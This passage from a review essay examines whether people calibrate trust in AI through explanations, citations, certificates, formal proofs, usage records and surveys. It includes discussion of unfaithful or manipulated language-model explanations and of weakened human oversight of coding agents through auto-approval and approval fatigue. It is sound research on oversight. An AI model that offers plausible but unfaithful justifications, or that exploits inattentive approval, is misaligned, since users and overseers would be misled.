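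The choice of tool mattered most for answers that combined several pieces of information. All three groups judged simple facts, such as whether a study took place in Scotland or Canada, about equally well. For lists and summaries, readers of the whole article were significantly more accurate than readers of the explanations. Short extracts can leave out information a summary needs, and participants who saw only three paragraphs tended to reject such answers too often. Irons and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so its findings need a separate test.

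### Showing the steps and working through them

A system can also show how it broke a problem down. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who had to decide whether ten claims were true. Each claim contained three smaller ones. For example, to judge a claim about an international agreement on trade in services, participants had to check whether the agreement is a treaty, whether it extends the trading system to services, and whether every member of the World Trade Organization belongs to it.

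Participants first reached their own verdict using extracts from Wikipedia, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right about seven claims and wrong about three. He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups:

- **Advice only:** participants saw only the AI's final verdict.
- **Steps shown:** they also saw the three smaller claims and the AI's answer to each.
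- **Steps worked through:** they had to judge each smaller claim themselves before seeing the AI's answers.
- **Steps and documents:** they also had to rate how useful each extract was.

The first two columns of results below are averages of the scores for individual claims. The last column shows how often people who began with a correct judgement kept it when the AI disagreed.

| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Kept a correct judgement against wrong advice |
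|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 86% | 34% | 73% |
| Steps shown | 86% | 24% | 47% |
| Steps worked through | 80% | 34% | 65% |
| Steps and documents | 74% | 32% | 46% |

Seeing the AI's steps made people more likely to give up a correct judgement. The steps added no new evidence, because all four groups had the same extracts. For each claim that the AI got wrong, at least one of the intermediate answers shown to participants was also wrong.

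Working through the steps prevented most of this harm but made people reject more good advice. He and colleagues conclude that the method can do better than plain advice when the AI is misleading. It did better on two of the three misleading claims but worse on the third, so the averages are the same, and three claims are too few to settle the matter.

Requiring people to rate the documents as well was meant to make them more careful, but it made the task more mentally demanding, and accuracy fell to 62% overall, compared with 71% for those who saw only the advice. Within the groups that worked through the steps, people who judged the smaller claims more accurately were also more accurate on the final verdict (70% versus 58%). The steps may have helped them, or they may already have been better at checking facts.

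Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although their reliance on the AI did, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the harm from showing the steps.

People who know a subject may get more from an AI's reasoning. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside AI systems. For part of each game, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer.

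For one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9, so the answer is nitrogen, number 7. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, number 6, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. A player who trusted the confidence scores would have chosen carbon, but could have spotted the mistake in seconds by following the reasoning. The team kept its original answer of nitrogen.

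Over the whole tournament, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect which AI systems wrote the explanations, since the 16 systems differed in many other ways. The features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations and a superficial resemblance to the question, were also not the ones that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning. The experts thus used explanations both for checking and as signs of quality.

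The players' most common mistake was to ignore good advice. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. They were especially likely to ignore a correct suggestion from one AI when the other agreed with their own wrong answer, and did so 64.5% of the time. A second opinion is therefore risky when it may share the user's mistake.

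### Warning people about a system's limits

Developers can also tell users in advance how a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with a representative sample of 418 people in the UK and a system that looks for melanoma, a type of skin cancer, in photographs. Each participant evaluated 15 of the system's predictions. With each photograph, they saw a melanoma score, a score estimating the prediction's reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

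Five groups received different introductions. One saw no example predictions, and others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

To measure how well trust was calibrated, Ventura and colleagues compared participants' ratings with the system's performance on the cases each participant saw. Only the warning about distorted photographs reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual cases. The set of 15 cases a participant happened to see explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

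Participants' calibration did not steadily improve with experience. This is unsurprising, because they never learned which predictions were correct, and few members of the public can recognise melanoma in a photograph. People need feedback as well as practice to learn when to trust a system.

A general warning has a similar weakness, because people learn from it that the system can fail but not whether it has failed on the photograph in front of them. Like the guesser in the earlier example, people who respond by trusting every prediction a little less may end up with about the right level of trust overall without getting better at picking out mistakes.

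Participants also struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. People who say they trust an AI's answer may therefore mean little more than that they think it is right.

### When a tool makes errors cheaper to find

The results differ largely because only some of the tools made errors easy to find. Readers could disprove Theta's claim about Brazil with one division, using the figures in its explanation, and they could check an extracted fact against three relevant paragraphs instead of searching the whole article. A fluent justification of a false answer gives readers no such way to check it, though it may look more helpful than the figures or the paragraphs.

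A convincing explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers come with convincing explanations almost as often. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer with a convincing explanation is then about 81% likely to be right (0.76/(0.76 + 0.18)). Now suppose the explanation includes a fact the user can look up, and that 95% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones would pass this check. An answer that passes is about 93% likely to be right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ratings were almost identical for good and bad justifications, which suggests that the first case is closer to what most people face when they can't check anything.

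Even a good tool exposes errors only to people who use it. In the two experiments on citations, people looked at the sources of 10% of answers in one and 26% in the other. Irons and colleagues, by contrast, excluded from their analysis any articles for which participants had barely consulted the supporting information, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. Their participants were also comparing a fact with a text in front of them, which is easier than assessing a claim about the world. The high error detection rates with articles and paragraphs therefore show how well people can spot errors when they check the supporting information, and everyday users will catch fewer.

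The presence of a researcher can also change how often people open sources. Kim and colleagues first ran a small study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. The rate of opening sources was 64%, more than twice the rate in the online experiment.

The group that had to rate every document did worst, so forcing people to put in more effort is not a reliable remedy. They had to do the extra work for every claim, including the seven that the AI got right. A better tool would direct people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Confidence scores might do this, but in the trivia tournament they were almost useless when the players and the AI disagreed, which is when players needed them most.

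These experiments provide more evidence about calibration than about whether checking replaces trust or complements it. None of them varied people's initial trust and the tool independently, as Bartling and colleagues did with employers and workers. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who were generally more inclined to trust technology followed the AI more and were less likely to keep a correct judgement when the AI advised otherwise. Trust therefore still mattered among people who had evidence to check, but the experiment does not show whether the visible steps made it matter more or less.

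### Explanations that do not show how the answer arose

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system produced its answer. Users often assume that a chatbot's explanations are faithful. Nine of the 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT believed that its replies at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One of them said that ChatGPT was trained "to provide answers that look like an explanation".

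Research supports scepticism about language models' explanations of their answers. Kim and colleagues cite several recent studies which found that these explanations often do not match the process that produced the answer. They also cite work showing that people can easily manipulate the explanations, for instance to defend false information. Users cannot reliably test whether an explanation matches that process without access to the system's internal workings, and even developers find this very hard.

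Several of the experiments used explanations that could not have been faithful. Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked it why that answer was correct. Irons and colleagues had one AI justify another's answers, including the false ones. Even the relevant citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment came from a web search that ran after ChatGPT had answered, so the linked pages played no part in the answer. One of the people thinking aloud wrongly took citations in general to mean that the information came from the source.

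The AI steps that He and colleagues displayed were more faithful to how their system worked. The system split each claim into the three parts it showed, answered each part separately and combined the results, although how it reached each answer remained hidden. Yet seeing these steps made people more likely to abandon a correct judgement, so faithfulness did not prevent over-reliance. Theta's sources reduced over-reliance without revealing anything about how Theta worked.

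An explanation helps someone decide whether an answer is right only to the extent that they can test its claims. For example, a reader can check that Brazil has about half of South America's population without knowing how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can therefore still be useful if the reader treats it as an argument to check and not as a report of the model's reasoning. The ethicists who prefer justifications to faithful explanations are right to that extent, but the experiment with extracted facts suggests that people will often accept a justification of a wrong answer.

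Faithfulness matters much more to someone who wants to know how a system will behave in other cases. Suppose a melanoma program flags a mole and lists its irregular border as the reason, when the program was actually responding to the ruler that doctors place beside suspicious moles. A doctor who looks at the border may agree with the explanation, and the diagnosis may even be correct. But the program could miss the next melanoma if the photograph has no ruler, and the doctor would have no reason to expect this from the explanation.

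A tester can discover the problem without the explanation by removing the ruler from the photograph and running the program again. The rotated and blurred photographs that Ventura and colleagues showed to participants came from tests like this. A single changed prediction may reveal a weakness, but measuring how common it is requires many photographs with known diagnoses. Patients don't have these, so they depend on a developer or auditor to do the testing and report it honestly.

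## Experiments with certificates and mathematical proofs

Patients can't test a melanoma program themselves, but a certificate or a mathematical proof could replace some of that testing. Experiments with these tools are therefore the most direct test of whether checking can replace trust. If it can, people should be willing to rely on a certified or proven system that they would otherwise be wary of.

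### What a certificate and a proof establish

A certificate's standard may cover how well the system works, or only how the company built and manages it. Certifiers can judge only what the company lets them examine.

Formal verification produces a proof about the system's behaviour. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, give the example of a robo-adviser, which is software that invests a client's money. Its developers might want to prove that a risk-averse client always gets a low-risk portfolio:

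for every x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

Here x is a client's answers to the adviser's questions, f(x) is the recommended portfolio, and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, a set of answers that marks the client as risk-averse but leads to a risky portfolio. If the solver finds one, the developers have a fault to fix. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every possible client.

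Testing gives weaker assurance. A questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so even 10,000 tests would cover less than 1% of them.

But the proof shows only that the robo-adviser follows the rule. It does not show that the questionnaire correctly identifies cautious clients, that the developers' definition of low risk is sensible, or that the portfolio will make money.

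### Four financial advisers

Tausch and colleagues tested how people respond to certificates and mathematical proofs. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and using an online bank's adviser to invest as much of it as they liked. Each participant got one of four advisers at random: an unlabelled robo-adviser called FinBot, a certified FinBot, a formally verified FinBot, or a certified human called Holger Müller.

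The certificate came from TÜV, a German organisation well known for inspecting cars. Participants who saw it also read that it did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. Those with the verified FinBot read that it was formally proven to function correctly, but that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes in its work.

| | Unlabelled FinBot | Certified FinBot | Verified FinBot | Certified human |
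|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability, out of 7 | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of knowing how the adviser works, out of 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average sum entrusted | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median sum entrusted | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust hardly differed between the three versions of FinBot, although Tausch and colleagues had expected it to be lowest for the unlabelled one and highest for the verified one. Given the group sizes, the proof is unlikely to have raised trust by more than about 0.1 points.

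The sums entrusted are harder to interpret. The median was €15,000 higher for the verified FinBot than for the unlabelled one, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that the proof may have influenced people's behaviour without their realising it. However, the differences between the three FinBots were not statistically significant. If the labels had no effect, differences this large between the averages would appear in about half of similar experiments. Many participants also chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could move the median a lot. The average was only €4,346 higher for the verified FinBot than for the unlabelled one, and the true effect could plausibly range from about €3,200 less to €11,900 more.

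A larger experiment, with 2,610 people, gives another reason to doubt that labels affect behaviour more than attitudes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The more explicit warnings slightly lowered trust but had little effect on how far the system's advice swayed people.

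Tausch and colleagues also report that people entrusted significantly more to the human than to the three FinBots taken together. But their test covers 257 people, which matches the combined size of the human and unlabelled groups alone, so it does not show that people preferred the human to a certified or verified FinBot.

The proof did make people feel they knew more about how FinBot worked. This impression may be false, since a statement that someone has proved a program correct explains very little about how it works.

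### News of a gain or a loss

Participants then learned how their investment had done after five imaginary years. Half of them, chosen at random, had gained 10% a year and the other half had lost 3% a year. An investment of €50,000 would have grown to about €80,500 or shrunk to about €42,900.

Whether the news was of a gain or a loss mattered far more than the labels. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, and dependability was 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Before the news, the three FinBots had differed in dependability by no more than 0.04.

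Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem because investment results depend on much besides the adviser's quality. The reaction does look excessive. Suppose a good adviser makes money in 70% of five-year periods and a poor one in 50%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the adviser is good at 58% after a gain and 38% after a loss, a fairly modest change from 50%. But the participants were right to pay some attention to the result, since the news attributed it to the adviser's strategy as well as the market. They could also learn something about returns from the result, which they could not from a proof about risk preferences.

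Tausch and colleagues had also predicted that a loss would damage trust more when the adviser had a certificate or proof, because people would feel misled. Their data did not clearly support this. Another experiment, *Certified But Imperfect*, may have found such an effect, according to OwnYourAI's summary. Its 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Beforehand, they trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19). Afterwards, the system's reliability mattered most, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate.

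According to the summary, people using an unreliable system also followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. This is only half of appropriate reliance, which also requires rejecting incorrect advice. A certificate that made people more willing to accept all advice would have the same effect.

### Why other labels raised trust

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a "Trustworthy AI" label, meant to show that a system had passed an independent assessment, increased both trust and people's stated intention to use the system. Labels that listed the principles behind the assessment worked better than a plain label. The first experiment used 128 volunteers recruited through social media and direct messages, with an average age of 28, so they may not represent the public well.

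The wording may explain part of the difference from FinBot. A label that calls a system trustworthy encourages people to judge it favourably, while FinBot's certificate came with a warning that the system might not work correctly. That warning was accurate, but companies may be tempted to leave such warnings out.

What a label covers may matter too. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) also found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the study's interviews, labels eased concerns about privacy and data protection but did less for concerns about performance. Someone choosing an investment adviser is likely to care a lot about performance.

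All these labels would raise trust just as much if the certifier had been careless. Graded labels can better help people tell good systems from bad ones. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels. Trust and the intention to use a product rose with its grade, and unlabelled products scored about the same as those with a middle grade, so a low grade acted as a warning. The lack of an ungraded certificate is a less clear warning, because the product may never have been assessed. People may still hold that lack against the product. De Almeida and colleagues found that participants who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less.

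### A threshold for labels

A threshold effect could reconcile some of these results. In *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment with 240 people that a seal of approval made a website seem more trustworthy only if its perceived trustworthiness without the seal was below a certain threshold. Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, found the same pattern in an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. Above the threshold, a seal also did not make visitors more likely to register with the site.

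If AI labels work the same way, they partly substitute for trust in the system. Suppose a seal raises an unknown lender's rating from 2 to 3 out of 5 and leaves a famous bank's at 4. The seal halves the gap between them, so the lender's lack of reputation matters less. Whether customers benefit depends on whether the lender deserves the higher rating.

Tausch and colleagues mention the threshold as a possible reason their labels had no effect on trust. This is hard to assess, because people rated the unlabelled FinBot near the middle of the scale and nobody has established where the threshold for an AI adviser lies. Until someone does, a researcher could use the threshold to explain almost any label's failure. A proper test would put the same label on AI systems that people trust to different degrees.

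*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes a similar asymmetry in a laboratory experiment on lie detection. When people relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing its quality, they did worse than they would have alone. Telling them how accurate it was removed the loss. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its quality. The information protected people by making them rely less on a bad system, whereas a website seal makes people trust a doubtful site more.

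### Misunderstanding the proof or doubting its source

A proof might fail to raise trust for two main reasons. People may not understand what it guarantees, or they may understand it but have no reason to believe whoever tells them about it.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that AI seals generally had no effect on trust, although trust in the AI system did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Of the seals studied, participants understood those for verification the least, yet they wanted verification the most. This suggests that people like the idea of a proof without knowing what it would show.

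The second finding suggests that a seal works better when people trust its issuer, even if the seal reduces their need to trust the system itself. If so, the philosophers' problem of who checks the checkers would affect ordinary users too. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who trust certifiers may differ from others in many ways. Only an experiment that randomly assigns issuers with different reputations could show that the issuer made the difference.

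People who use password managers, which store and generate passwords, seem to have the same mixture of enthusiasm and confusion. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, surveyed 200 people, and 86.5% said they would be more willing to use a password manager that was "mathematically correct". One participant said that "mathematics doesn't lie". However, 76.5% said the same about certification by the "Password Manager Security Group", which the researchers had invented to test whether people would approve of anything that sounded good, as many evidently did.

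In an earlier study, ten people tried a password manager with green icons beside the features that formal verification could cover. Three thought the whole program was verified, and one said this was because the icon appeared in several places. The proof could lead these users to rely too much on the unverified parts.

FinBot's introduction could have caused a similar misunderstanding, because participants might have taken "correct functioning" to mean good returns. The portfolio may also have made the proof harder to believe. The verified FinBot was supposed to respect each client's preferences, but every participant saw the same mixture of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. A cautious participant who noticed the cryptocurrencies therefore had reason to doubt that FinBot was following their preferences.

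To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary how well participants understand the proof and, independently, who vouches for it. They would need to test participants' understanding and choose an outside body that participants already trust. The invented figures below show the share of clients who would let the adviser invest without checking the portfolio's risk themselves.

| What participants receive | If poor understanding is the obstacle | If distrust of the source is the obstacle |
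|---|---|---|
| Short statement from the bank | 40% | 40% |
| Full explanation from the bank | 60% | 40% |
| Short statement confirmed by a trusted outside body | 40% | 60% |
| Full explanation confirmed by a trusted outside body | 60% | 60% |

If both obstacles have to be removed, only the values in the last row would rise. Tausch and colleagues are planning a follow-up with a longer explanation of formal verification and financial incentives. This should help test whether poor understanding is the obstacle, but they would also have to vary the source to test the other explanation.

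The decision in such an experiment must also depend on what the proof covers. Someone who understands and believes a proof about risk could still sensibly refuse to invest more, because the proof does not cover returns. To find out whether the proof replaces trust, researchers would also have to vary participants' initial trust in the adviser, as Bartling and colleagues did with employers.

### The limits of imaginary choices

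Tausch and colleagues ran a vignette study, in which people read about an imaginary situation and say what they would do. Participants could not lose any real money, and the money in the scenario was a windfall rather than savings. People with their own savings at stake might examine a certificate more carefully or insist on a human.

It is also unclear who the participants thought was vouching for the proof. Some may have accepted it as a given fact of the scenario, while others may have read it as the bank's advertising. Real customers hear about a proof from someone with an interest in the sale, so the experiment may not capture the doubts they would have.

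A vignette also cannot show whether people relied on the right system. FinBot does not exist, so nobody can say whether €50,000 was too much or too little to entrust to it. An experiment on calibration needs working systems of known quality, including some that were wrongly certified.

Members of the public may also be the wrong people to study. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers, such as those who choose software for a bank, may make better use of a proof because they can learn what it covers. If so, a proof could protect the bank's customers without changing how much they trust the system, as long as the buyers reject systems that lack one.

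## Usage records and surveys: how people check AI in practice

Usage records can show how people treat an AI system they use every day, unlike an experiment with an imaginary investment, because they capture what people did with a real product when no experimenter had set them a task. Surveys add what people want and what they think they do, although people may remember being more careful than they were.

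One large set of records comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent writes software and acts on the user's computer, for instance by changing files and running commands. By default, Claude Code asks the user for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

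People give an agent more freedom and also interrupt it more, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise it. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. When actions are approved automatically, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent partway.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose people's habits under each setting never change, and that the shares of sessions also hold for turns. Let a be the percentage of turns that people interrupt when they approve actions one by one, and b the percentage when approval is automatic. Then:

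- 0.8a + 0.2b = 5 for new users
- 0.6a + 0.4b = 9 for experienced users
- so a = 1 and b = 21

The move to automatic approval could account for the whole rise in interruptions if people interrupted one turn in five under automatic approval and one in a hundred otherwise. That gap is very large, so something else may have contributed. Comparing interruption rates under the two settings would show how much of the rise came from the move.

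People interrupt AI agents for reasons besides catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

It is also hard to tell from interruptions how closely people were watching. A developer who watches the agent for half an hour and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who has left the desk. Developers can also read or test the finished code, which neither figure includes. More automatic approval does not necessarily mean less oversight, as Anthropic says, but the records do not show that oversight stayed the same.

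### Whether users came to trust the agent more

Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". If trust means less monitoring, as in some formal models, turning off the approval requests is close to trust by definition. If trust means a willingness to depend on the agent, the rise has several other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions.

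Because of the default setting, people may switch to automatic approval without having come to trust the AI more. Everyone starts with manual approval, so someone who would have been happy with automatic approval on the first day may take weeks to find the option or bother to change it.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. These have more steps, which makes approving each one tedious, and need more human input, which leads to more interruptions. Both figures could therefore rise without any change in trust. Anthropic found a similar pattern in agents that its customers had built on its models, where people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic made these estimates using Claude, its own AI model, which sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

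The figures may also reflect which users stayed. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five or more a day, which is hardly typical. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always choose automatic approval and the other 800 never do. If 120 of the first group and 180 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits.

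Changes in the user base may already have affected another of Anthropic's measures, the length of the longest turns (roughly the top one in a thousand). Between October 2025 and January 2026, these grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They then became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users may partly explain the decline, along with a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

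The longest turns grew smoothly, which is the best evidence that better models were not the only cause. If they had been, turn length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a new model. Growing trust would fit the smooth growth, but so would more ambitious tasks or steady improvements to the product.

The records do show that experienced users relied on the agent with fewer approvals. The students in Goeschl and Jarke's study also checked less after the early rounds when checks cost money, but they had only one way to check. To find out whether individual developers change with experience, Anthropic could follow the same people from their first session and compare tasks of similar difficulty. Randomly assigning the default setting to new users would show how much of the change comes from the setting.

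### Approving without paying attention

Manual approval protects users only if they think about what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention.

The 93% approval rate does not prove fatigue, since a careful user would also approve most requests from a good agent. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them for harmful actions. A careful user might refuse those 20 and another 50 that were merely unhelpful, approving 93%. A user who refused 70 requests at random would also approve 93%, but would probably stop only one or two of the harmful actions.

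Anthropic does not report any measure of attention. The company also has a reason to stress how tiresome approval requests are, because the article introduces a feature that reduces their number. Still, fatigue is plausible when a person clicks "approve" hundreds of times and almost never needs to refuse. Researchers could measure it by inserting harmless but clearly wrong requests and recording how many people approve them early and late in a session.

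If users often tire of approval requests and approve many without reading them, turning on automatic approval removes less checking than it appears to. Someone who approves 50 requests unread and then reviews the finished code may even catch fewer errors than someone who uses automatic approval and spends the time saved on the review.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Many experienced users choose to avoid approval requests, which supports the claim about friction. The records don't show whether approving every action would make agents safer, since neither automatic approval nor interruptions measure harm.

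### Why coding may be a special case

Developers can usually test an agent's work and compare it with the previous version before releasing it. Anthropic warns that people may change their methods of oversight more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. A doctor, for example, can't run a diagnosis to see whether it works.

The wider data on customers' agents add little evidence about such fields. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million actions in the sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. One medical use was retrieving patients' records for people who asked for them. Claude scored this use at 3.2 out of 10 for autonomy, meaning the agents mostly seemed to be following explicit instructions. The score doesn't measure how closely doctors check an AI system's judgement.

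Driving allows even less time for checking. A driver supervising an automated car may have only a second or two to notice a mistake and can't undo a collision, so waiting until something looks wrong could be too late. Waiting is reasonable with a coding agent because a developer can let the agent finish and then reject its work.

Even among developers, these records describe heavy users. According to a later Anthropic analysis, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash twice a year has much less chance to learn how it fails.

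### Trust and checking among frequent chatbot users

People often check a chatbot's answer by searching the web or asking a colleague, and neither check appears in the chatbot's own records. Researchers can ask about these checks directly in surveys. For *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, 67% of whom used chatbots every day. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their agreement with statements including "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and one saying that they double-checked information before acting on it.

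About 67% of respondents agreed that they double-checked the answers, and 37% agreed that they trusted them. Pyae found no detectable link between trust and checking (r = .01, where 0 means no linear relationship). If people check because they lack trust, the correlation should be negative. The 95% confidence interval ran from −.15 to +.17, so the data are compatible with a weak link in either direction but not a moderate one.

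Pyae concludes that frequent users check the chatbot's responses as a matter of routine, and some participants described doing so. One usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but always checked the response anyway.

However, the near-zero correlation (r = .01) depends partly on five participants who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Someone who answers 5 to every question appears both very trusting and very careful, which can hide a negative relationship among everyone else. Without those five, the correlation was −.12, with an interval from −.28 to +.04. This is still not statistically significant, but it is in the direction expected under the traditional view that trusting people check less.

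Pyae also measured trust and checking with a single question each. Answers to a single question are noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people:

true r = observed r / √(reliability of trust × reliability of checking)

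If both questions had a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation of −.12 would correspond to a true correlation of −.20, and the lower end of the interval, −.28, would correspond to about −.47. The two questions' actual reliabilities are unknown, but Pyae accepts the general point and does not claim to have proved that trust and checking are independent.

The participants were a convenience sample from technology-oriented online communities. Around 70% were students, and about three-quarters came from computing or engineering. People with this background may have learned to check all computer output, however much they trust it. Trust might have more effect on checking among people without that habit.

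A correlation near zero could also result from two effects that cancel out. Distrust may lead people to check more, which would make the correlation negative. Checking and finding that the answers are right may lead them to trust more, which would make it positive. A survey taken at a single moment cannot separate these effects.

A general question about trust also doesn't show how people treat different kinds of answers. When Pyae asked respondents what they always verified, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Someone can trust a chatbot to suggest names for a café but still check every figure it gives for the café's business plan. Researchers studying whether trust affects checking would do better to ask how much people trust particular answers and record whether they checked them.

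### A hint that oversight makes trust matter less

Pyae's survey also contains a clue about whether checking substitutes for trust. Participants reported how satisfied they were with chatbots, and Pyae combined four habits into an oversight score: double-checking answers, asking for improvements, correcting mistakes and wanting to approve automatic actions. In a statistical model of satisfaction, the contribution of one extra point of trust was:

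0.407 − 0.165 × (oversight score − average oversight score)

For a person one point below average on oversight, an extra point of trust was associated with 0.57 more points of satisfaction, compared with only 0.24 for someone one point above average. Trust was less strongly linked to satisfaction among people who exercised more oversight, as expected if trust and oversight are substitutes.

There are good reasons not to rely on this result. Satisfaction averaged 4.2 out of 5, so people who scored high on both trust and oversight had little room to report higher satisfaction, which alone could produce the pattern. The result was also no longer statistically significant after Pyae removed seven participants who were under 18 or didn't use chatbots. Satisfied users may still be making bad decisions. Of the four habits, double-checking had the weakest association with satisfaction, so the oversight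 score may reflect improving answers more than finding errors.

### The work of checking in Kenya and Nigeria

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 people in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work of using AI systems that fit local languages, knowledge and internet connections badly. They treated checking as a burden on users and a way of coping with unreliable answers, not as a measure of trust.

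About 85% of participants said they checked AI answers against other sources, most often Google. The rate was 91.5% among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources and 80.8% among the rest, a statistically significant difference. Complaints about language, culture or difficulty with prompts made no clear difference, so people seem to check mainly when they doubt the information, not whenever a system frustrates them.

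Frequent checking could also lead to more complaints, because people who check more find more errors. Someone who never checks may have received just as many wrong answers without noticing.

Among participants who complained of slow answers or weak internet signals, 80.7% checked, compared with 87.2% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, but it fits the models in which people check less when checking is harder, because opening another page takes time and mobile data. A cited source is less useful to someone who has trouble loading it, so they may need the relevant passage in the answer itself.

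The 85% figure is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in the experiments on citations, where people ignored the sources of most answers. Oyemike and colleagues counted anyone who reported using an outside source as someone who checks. If 85% of people each check one answer in ten, they check only 8.5% of all answers. Pyae's findings don't cover all answers either, because participants described what they do before acting on information, and people never act on many of the answers they read.

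Neither sample represents the public. Oyemike and colleagues recruited mainly through social media and professional networks, and 95% of their participants were under 35. Both surveys also relied on self-reports, and respondents may exaggerate how much they check AI because checking sounds responsible.

### Taking advice without handing over the decision

Other surveys ask how much authority people would give to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 55% trusted AI chatbots in 2025, while about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Seekr's *The AI trust-verification gap*, a blog post from an AI vendor, puts trust in chatbots at 56% in the most recent round.

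The gap in trust between chatbots and companies is hard to interpret because the questions differed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that people rated how much they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, but how much they trusted companies to do what is right. A person might think a company serves its customers well but treats its workers or competitors badly. Asking the same question about both would give a fairer comparison.

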